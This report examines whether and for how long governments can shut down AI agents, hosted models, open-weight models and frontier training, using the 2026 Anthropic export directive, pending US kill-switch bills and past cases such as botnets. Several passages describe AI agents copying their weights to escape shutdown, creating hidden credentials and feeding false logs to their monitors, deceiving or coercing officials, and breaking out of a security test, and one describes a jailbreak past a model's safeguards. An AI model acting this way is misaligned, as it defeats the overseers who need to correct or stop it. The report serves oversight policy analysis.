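# How long governments will be able to shut down or restrain autonomous systems

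## What does it mean for a government to be able to stop an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is software or a machine that acts for long periods without a person approving each step. Examples include AI agents that write code or send email for a user, fleets of driverless cars, and self-executing contracts, which are programs that move money when certain conditions are met. Governments can stop or restrict such systems by ordering a company to withdraw a product, suspending an operating permit, seizing equipment or, as a last resort, cutting off a building's electricity.

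The answer depends on what the government is trying to stop. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, by the journalist Hall, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, says a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial", since someone only has to unplug a cable. Doing the same on a global scale, he says, would be "an almost impossible thing to do". The difference comes from how people build and run AI models.

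### Models, chips and computation

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. When a user types a question, a computer turns it into numbers and combines them with the weights to produce an answer. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model, whether or not its developer agrees. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive.

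Training is the process that creates the weights. Computers adjust these numbers over and over, using huge quantities of text and other data, until the model's output improves. Inference is running the finished model. A frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, by Barnett's figures, and can then run on a cluster of only a few. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), points out that this matters for switching a model off, because a finished model can run in many more places than could have trained it, and those places are smaller and harder to spot.

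The usual unit of training computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a round figure for an AI chip, would need about 3,200 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten thousand such chips, running continuously at full speed, would need a little under four months. Frontier training therefore happens in large data centres, which inspectors can find. Some laws and proposals rely on this by setting a compute threshold, a limit or trigger at a given amount of training computation.

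Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards, for instance by training it a little further.

### Five targets

The easiest system for a government to stop is one that a single company hosts. The company holds the weights, and every request passes through servers that it owns or rents. Powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single machine to switch off (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). But the company controls all of those computers, so an order to the company can be enough. In June 2026, a US export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models worldwide (Small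 Wars Journal, *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026).

A fleet of machines under permit, such as driverless taxis, is somewhat harder to stop. The operator needs official permission to run the cars, and they drive openly in the regulator's territory, so the regulator has little trouble establishing its authority or finding them. Stopping them safely is harder. Hundreds may be moving, some with passengers inside, and a command to halt immediately could leave cars across junctions and in front of fire stations. The regulator also needs the operator's data link to the cars, unless it is willing to have the police tow them one by one.

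Once other people have copied a model's weights, the developer can close its own service, but the other copies will keep running. Barnett thinks authorities might still contain a leak to a limited group, though it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. If thousands of people had downloaded the weights and the model needed only a few chips to run, preventing its use could become effectively impossible.

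A halt is a coordinated, worldwide stop to the training of more capable models. It is a different kind of task from withdrawing one product, because it aims to prevent new models from being created. Any government can forbid training on its own soil, but its rivals may continue, and a dangerous model from any country endangers all of them. A halt therefore requires agreement among states and some way for each to check on the others.

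A system that keeps itself running would be the hardest to stop. Barnett describes future AI systems that could acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts, abilities that researchers call autonomous replication and adaptation. Such a system has no operator whom a government could order to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report on drastic countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics on the ground. Barnett adds that even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

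This order roughly follows the number of parties who would have to cooperate. On technical difficulty alone, Barnett would rank stopping a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded as harder than stopping training worldwide, because training takes thousands of chips and running a model does not.

### Five conditions

For any of these targets, a government needs five things. It needs legal authority to intervene. It has to know that the system exists and where it runs. It needs physical access to the machines, or power over a company that has it. It has to be able to act fast enough. And it has to be willing to accept the consequences of intervening.

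The legal authority to stop an AI system is less settled than people tend to assume. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so swiftly within the law. They accept that nobody would wait for a judge if the system threatened civilisation. They are concerned with a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify, where officials would still feel bound by the rules and would realistically have to go through the courts to shut it down.

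Whether a government can reach an autonomous system depends partly on what it knows. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists what officials would have to find out before issuing an order: where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, which party controls that measure, and how to contact that party. The party may be a cloud company or network provider that had no part in building the model.

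Some companies have begun planning to respond within minutes. According to Axios, OpenAI's responders must pause an agent's activity unless they can establish within half an hour that the alarm was false. A court order takes longer than that, and an agent may need less time to act. Colgan and colleagues warn that a shutdown is unlikely to work on a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere before officials have detected it and issued an order. They write that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device.

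The Brown white paper lists six increasingly blunt responses. Officials would first monitor the system, then ask for it to be voluntarily disconnected from networks, then shut down the model, the data centre, its network links (by compulsion) and finally the electricity grid. Each failure pushes officials towards measures that harm more bystanders. Vermeer doubts that even the milder measures would be used much, because the incentives are "just not aligned" when shutting a system down harms the competitiveness and operations of whoever does it.

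Britain is an example of how lacking one condition, in this case reach, can leave a government unable to stop a system. Computer Weekly reported on a proposed amendment to a cyber security bill that would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September 2026 the government rejected calls for a power of this kind. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted in Lloyd's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the reason was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. Ministers would still lack reach even if Parliament had granted the power and they knew which model to stop, could act within the hour and accepted the consequences. The Business, Innovation,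 Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) observes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. Ministers could cut off British users from those models but could not stop the models from running.

The government's argument is weaker for an agent running on servers in Britain, because a minister's order would apply to them. The same parliamentary committee lists the lack of a power to halt deployment as one of ten critical gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

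A capable AI system could deliberately make several of the five conditions fail together, so their failures would not be independent. Colgan and colleagues describe an agent that a firm has adapted for commercial hacking and that then breaks into hospitals and utilities. The agent creates login credentials that appear in no inventory and gives its operator false logs, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing. Such a system could also deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order the shutdown.

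### What makes a system hard to unplug

Much of the technical writing on off-switches is about whether an AI system with a task to finish would have reason to resist shutdown. In *Can’t we just unplug it?*, Sourbut focuses instead on the mechanics of stopping a system, under the name "un-unpluggability". Sourbut was responding to officials at the British Foreign Office, who had asked whether people could simply unplug AI if it became too dangerous. A wildfire or a large bank can be very hard to stop, for reasons that can be understood without a theory of its motives.

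Sourbut lists six properties that can make a system hard to stop. Rapidity means that the system gains power faster than people can react, like a flash flood. Imperceptibility means that people don't notice its power, or notice the power but not the harm, as with a coup that depends on treachery. Robustness comes from redundancy. The internet, for example, has no single point of failure, so an attacker must find and disable each part. Dependence means that other valuable things rely on the system, as they do on banks and power stations, so the people who own or enjoy those things have reason to oppose its removal. Defence includes weapons, hacking, public relations and legal protection, any of which may deter people without being used. Expansionism means replication and growth, as in computer viruses and invasive species, and it tends to bring the other properties with it.

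Most of these properties undermine a particular condition for stopping a system. Rapidity leaves a government too little time to act, imperceptibility keeps it from knowing what the system is doing, robustness puts the system beyond its reach, and dependence makes a shutdown more harmful. Defence can undermine any of the conditions, including legal authority. Sourbut holds that enough of any one property can prevent a government from stopping a system.

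The account classifies by analogy and does not measure how far any existing AI system has gone in any of the six directions. Sourbut's view that AI systems of the time could not build redundancy for themselves looks dated now that Colgan and colleagues have reported on agents that move between devices. The remarks on incentives have held up better. Developers want their products to be reliable, fast and indispensable, so ordinary commercial engineering will produce robustness, rapidity and dependence even if no AI system resists anybody. Sourbut expected dependence to matter first, and thought emotional attachment to AI companions might count for as much as economic need. Sourbut says little about who would do the unplugging, and admits this gap.

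### The option to restrain, and its several windows

Barnett's paper defines preserving the option to restrain AI development as ensuring that major governments "would retain the capacity to impose sufficient restrictions" if they came to see further frontier development as an unacceptable risk. A government can want this option without wanting to use it. The definition concerns the development of new models more than the withdrawal of existing ones, and it refers to governments in the plural because a state that holds back alone risks falling behind its rivals.

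Whether a government's powers are "sufficient" depends on what it wants to do. Powers that could slow training for half a year might be useless for a ten-year stop. Barnett, who has also co-written a paper on the technical requirements for a halt, thinks the difference is smaller than it appears, because a state must be able to monitor what its AI chips are doing to slow or steer AI development, and a halt requires largely the same capabilities. The exception is a government that accepts much lower assurance, for example by relying on lawsuits after the event or on companies' own safety reports. Barnett then lists fifteen ways governments could lose the option to halt.

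A government's window of control over a system is the period in which it could still stop or restrict that system with consequences it would accept. The window differs for each of the five targets. For a hosted service, it stays open as long as some government has power over the company and its servers, which could be decades. For an open-weight model, it closes for most purposes on the day of release, and many such models have already been released. For worldwide training, it depends on whether governments can find the chips and on algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation. For a self-running system, the window may close when the system first copies itself elsewhere.

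Each window ends at a point of no return, after which that kind of intervention can no longer succeed. Barnett warns that people may recognise this point only after they have passed it. The windows also differ between governments. In the British case, Washington could reach a model on American servers that London could not. A date for when governments will lose the ability to stop autonomous systems is therefore meaningful only for a particular target and a particular government or group of governments.

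## What can governments switch off today, and under what powers?

Governments have suspended AI services several times since 2023, but most of those orders took effect in only one country. In June 2026, a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide within hours. That order is the best available evidence of what a government can do when it has jurisdiction over a developer that controls access to the weights.

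### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had heavy safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

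Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers that the government had learned of. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Officials also seem to have tried persuasion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites Politico for the claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily.

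The binding order arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the order cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer the same day. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

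The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood from what officials told it orally that someone had shown the government one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company complied and objected the same evening. It argued that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a jailbreak, and that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It wrote that applying the government's standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

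Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. In its tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also leads to more refusals of harmless coding requests. These findings come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

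The government let access resume in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a select group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than the public model, Fable 5, but returned first, presumably because officials could choose who used it. On the evening of 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 had by then been offline for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and it returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

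Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the models no longer needed an export licence. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. The company also promised officials early access to any new model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and staff to help them test it.

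### The probable legal basis

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because press reports named Lutnick as the official who issued the order. That Act lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The department can also privately notify a company, in what is called an "is-informed" letter, that the company needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule.

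The instrument is useful in an emergency because officials can use it without first publishing a rule or going to court. It is less suited to shutting a system down, because export law governs who receives a technology. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even within the United States, so the order could cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. But as Anthropic described it, the order did not forbid the company from serving American citizens. If the legal ground was weapons of mass destruction, it is also unclear how a tool for finding software flaws relates to them, and outsiders cannot check without the letter.

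Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented. The secrecy also made the motive hard to judge. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and some observers suspected that the administration had singled the company out. But Just Security makes a fair point that unless the government adopts broader safety rules for AI, Commerce may have only one-off private directives to use.

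### What the order could and could not stop

Anthropic made a frontier model unavailable in every country within hours of receiving an order by letter. If Politico's account is right, a request had already failed, so Anthropic complied because the order had legal force.

Anthropic's position explains a good deal of the speed. It is an American company that relies on federal contracts, and in June it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove observes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing. A firm with less to lose might have delayed or gone to court. Fable 5 had also been on general release for only three days, so probably few businesses had built much around it, and customers could use Opus 4.8 instead.

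The worldwide shutdown was partly an accident, because Anthropic could not tell Americans from other users and so cut them off too. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If developers build such controls, a similar order would leave the model running for Americans, including any American whose agent was causing the trouble.

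Anthropic also kept the weights, without which it could not have restored the service 18 days later. The order blocked access to the model but did not delete it.

Other companies' models remained available. According to Anthropic, anyone who wanted to find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report could have used GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 throughout. The US government could have sent OpenAI a similar letter, but it had no such power over Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes Kimi and is known for releasing open-weight models.

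The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, asking the company to limit the rollout to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This was only a request, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because a rival had just lost its flagship product for 18 days. Limiting a release is also easier than withdrawing a model the public already depends on. Whether such requests amount to licensing without a statute is disputed, and as of October the administration had still not published the framework behind them (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

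### Suspensions in other countries

Italy was the first Western country to suspend a major chatbot. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. In response, OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

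The Garante found DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, much harder to deal with. In January 2025 the companies behind it told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model, so Italians could still run it on their own machines or through other companies that hosted a copy.

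In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia used their own networks to block Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, within a day of each other, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Such a block stops ordinary users, but anyone with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, can get around it. Malaysia lifted its block later that month and Indonesia followed at the start of February, after xAI offered more safeguards.

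The narrowest of these restrictions was in China. During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, for which more than 13 million students had registered, several leading Chinese chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs during exam hours. Tencent and Moonshot, whose chatbots Yuanbao and Kimi were among them, told users the restriction was meant to keep the exam fair. If officials ordered it, they did not publish the order. Competing companies disabled the same function on the same days and restored it afterwards, which suggests that domestic developers can coordinate a precise, temporary restriction when the state has a strong interest in one.

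Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia were mainly using access to their markets as leverage. The companies behind ChatGPT and Grok changed their products within weeks, but their models kept running elsewhere. Blocking local access may be enough for a chatbot, because the harm that concerns regulators usually comes from local people using the service. But if Italy blocked its citizens from reaching an autonomous agent hosted abroad, the agent could still send email to Italians or break into an Italian company's computers.

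### Which powers are in force

The table is current as of early December 2026. Each power that has taken effect was either written for another purpose or covers a limited territory. The American bills designed for shutting down AI systems are all still pending.

| Law or proposal | Who could act | What would trigger action | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department | Security concerns about foreigners' access | **In force**; the probable basis of the June 2026 order |
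| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | A breach of the Act, or serious concern about systemic risk | **In force**; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU data protection law | National regulators | Unlawful use of personal data | **In force**; Italy used it in 2023 and 2025 |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | Chinese regulators | A serious violation, or refusal to correct one | **In force** since August 2023 |
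| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A listed incident that has already occurred | Pending in a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | New Commerce regulator | Findings that a model is dangerous | Pending; one sponsor is revising it |
| MONITOR Act (US) | New Commerce regulator | Release without approval | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency | Discussion draft |
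| Amendment to UK cyber security bill | A minister | A compromised system likely to cause severe harm | The government rejected it in September 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | State attorney general, through the courts | A breach of duties that included being able to shut a model down | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |

Article 93 of the AI Act gives the European Commission power over general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The procedure is not designed for a fast-moving emergency. Before asking a developer to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must have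 evaluated the model and found serious, substantiated grounds for concern, and it may first open what the Act calls a structured dialogue. Its authority also covers only the European market, so an American developer could comply fully with a recall and still offer the model everywhere else.

A separate provision, Article 79(5), lets national authorities order the withdrawal of access to a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, according to NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a July 2026 legal briefing for British businesses. According to the briefing, probably no one yet knows how this would work when the system runs outside the EU and the harm occurs inside it. This may remain unclear for a while, because a later amendment has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

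China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend a public service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. For services offered from abroad, the national internet regulator can have other bodies take technical measures, which in practice means blocking. These powers are broad for companies inside China, but the measures exempt work on models that aren't offered to the public.

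### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the bill that comes closest to a general off-switch. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent in one of its own security tests had broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

The bill has two parts. Under the first, the Department of Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would write rules within 90 days of enactment. These would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the rules, the agency would have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the operations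 that depend on it to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The second part is the emergency power. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a company to act if a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

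- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

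A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where it could and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and if the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. This would settle much of what was unclear in June by providing a named authority, a published test, a duty to report to Congress and judicial review after an order is issued.

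The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has happened, so a credible warning would not be enough. The June directive would almost certainly have failed this test, since it rested on a jailbreak that researchers had found and reported before anyone was harmed. The trigger is otherwise broad, because three of the four kinds of incident require no minimum amount of damage. Read literally, it would let the Secretary intervene after a model hid a single action from a monitor, although the response would have to be proportionate.

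The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach that prompted the bill began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not yet released. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stops applying once an agent escapes, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "structured testing", so a company could contest the point while the agent was still at large.

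The rules on coverage leave further gaps. The bill covers a system only if it took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Taken literally, the revenue test would exempt even a leading developer's new model, because the model would have earned nothing in the year before its release. Fable 5 would have been exempt in June 2026. A company that gives its weights away may never reach the revenue figure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could close these gaps, because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year and to consider how developers make their weights available. Even then, a shutdown order would apply only to the company, not to people who hold copies of the weights.

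Penalties would run to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. For a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold, the higher fine would be about fifteen times its average daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue, which a determined management could afford for some time. The department could also ask the Attorney General to go to court.

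Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Bills that would act before release

Three other American proposals would intervene earlier. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them in *Transformer*, an AI policy newsletter that plainly favours strong regulation. Each proposal would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

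The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version in July. It would have prevented states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revision contains no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, so it is unclear how the regulator would decide whether a model was dangerous enough to block.

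Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would go further by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Independent organisations would test the models. The Kill Switch Act instead puts the burden of proof on the Secretary, who has to establish that something has gone wrong before a model can be stopped.

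The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed in early December. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, which would cover the kind of unreleased model that the Kill Switch Act may miss. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models became more capable and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues take to include the power to ban fully automated AI research.

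The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim considers this delay the draft's biggest problem, given the pace of AI progress, and that seems right. Six months after the June directive, there is still no statute authorizing the administration's practice of reviewing models before release, and none of these bills has passed a committee.

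### Proposals that failed

In September 2026, British ministers rejected an MP's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have created a shutdown power. To use it, the government would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the technology had been compromised and was likely to cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. Unlike the American Kill Switch Act, the amendment would have let the government act before the harm occurred.

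According to NEPIC's briefing, Britain's Export Control Act 2002 does not mention AI but applies to a range of software and technology with civilian and military uses, which could include it. A minister might therefore copy the American method against a British developer. The Act would not directly prevent a British company from using British technology at home, so a government that wanted to stop a system inside the country would be relying on the same accident that made the June order so sweeping. The briefing also warns that Washington can cut British users off "with the mere sending of a letter".

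California came close to requiring an off-switch two years before Congress took up the idea. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The attorney general could have sued developers who did not meet their duties under the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. However, he agreed with the bill's author that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

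The bill's definition of a full shutdown covered the training of a model, the model itself and any modified versions, but only if the developer controlled them. Without that limit, nobody could have released an open-weight model in California and complied with the law.

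## How have governments fared against earlier systems that were hard to stop?

Forecasters often start from a comparison class, a set of past cases similar enough to the current one to suggest how it may turn out. No earlier technology is much like an AI agent, but driverless cars, automated trading, botnets, Bitcoin mining and self-executing contracts each resemble one in some respect, and governments have tried to stop or restrain all five.

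### Driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck and trapped the pedestrian. California's Department of Motor Vehicles complained that Cruise did not at first hand over the full video, according to *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*, while Cruise said it had shared the video promptly.

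On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives grounds that include unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date, though Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board. The state issued the order 22 days after the collision, and part of the difficulty was finding out what had happened.

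Cruise halted its robotaxis across the United States in response to an order that applied only in California. Its parent company, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The same regulator imposed a narrower restriction in November 2026, when it barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from the state's freeways. Several Waymo cars had driven into active construction zones, and the department found that the company's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Dnistran, *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*). On 17 November Waymo said it had stopped using freeways nationwide (CNA, *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban*, 2026), though its cars kept running on city streets.

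Both companies did more than the law required. They probably had little choice, since similar software drives their cars in every state and they depend on the goodwill of other regulators.

### Automated trading

Trading algorithms can do a lot of damage before anyone has time to order a shutdown. In August 2012, faulty software at the American broker Knight Capital cost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Since January 2018, European rules have therefore required trading firms to build an off-switch in advance.

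Article 12 of the EU's trading rules requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, though the firm doesn't need one button connected to every system.

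Trading venues need a kill function too. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member is technically unable to do so, or after a regulator suspends trading. CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019) gives BrokerTec, a venue the company owns, a separate procedure for cancellations that a regulator initiates.

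American stock exchanges also halt together when prices fall too far. On four days in March 2020, they all stopped trading for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 share index fell 7 per cent. These halts are meant to give people time to think, and trading resumed each time.

The system works because every order must pass through a licensed venue and someone must answer for it. An AI agent that sends email or rents a server passes through no such checkpoint. A firm's kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so it does not reverse completed trades.

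### The Emotet botnet

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. Emotet began in 2014 as a program for attacking bank accounts. Its operators later used it to break into computers through infected email attachments and sold the access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. Several hundred servers around the world managed the infected machines, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021).

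In January 2021, authorities from eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Ukraine, took control of Emotet's control servers. Britain's National Crime Agency had worked with its partners for nearly two years to map them, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*. The police then redirected the infected machines to their own servers. On 25 April, German police sent those machines a module that uninstalled Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021). They could clean computers far outside Germany because the malware installed whatever its control servers sent.

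Emotet was back by mid-November, almost ten months after the takedown. Another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on machines already infected with TrickBot, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). The new network was small at first and not yet sending spam.

The police had arrested two people, but others still had Emotet's code, the skill to use it, and customers. Researchers at the security firm AdvIntel, cited in Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*, thought the operators of the Conti ransomware had done much to bring Emotet back. Stefano De Blasi, an analyst at the security company Digital Shadows, told SiliconANGLE (2021) that takedowns often halt such operations for a while but usually have no permanent effect.

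### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that guess numbers until one passes a test set by the network. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to a public ledger and earns new coins. The network's total computing power, called its hashrate, is measured in exahashes per second. One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

China had 75 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining power in September 2019, but its share was already falling when the government banned mining in June 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the worldwide hashrate fell by 38 per cent that month, roughly China's share before the ban. The hashrate was lowest on 27 June, at 57 exahashes per second.

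China's ban removed more than a third of the Bitcoin network's computing power within weeks, but miners shipped machines abroad, mainly to the United States, Kazakhstan and Russia, and the network recovered within six months. By 21 December 2021 it was back to 194 exahashes, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

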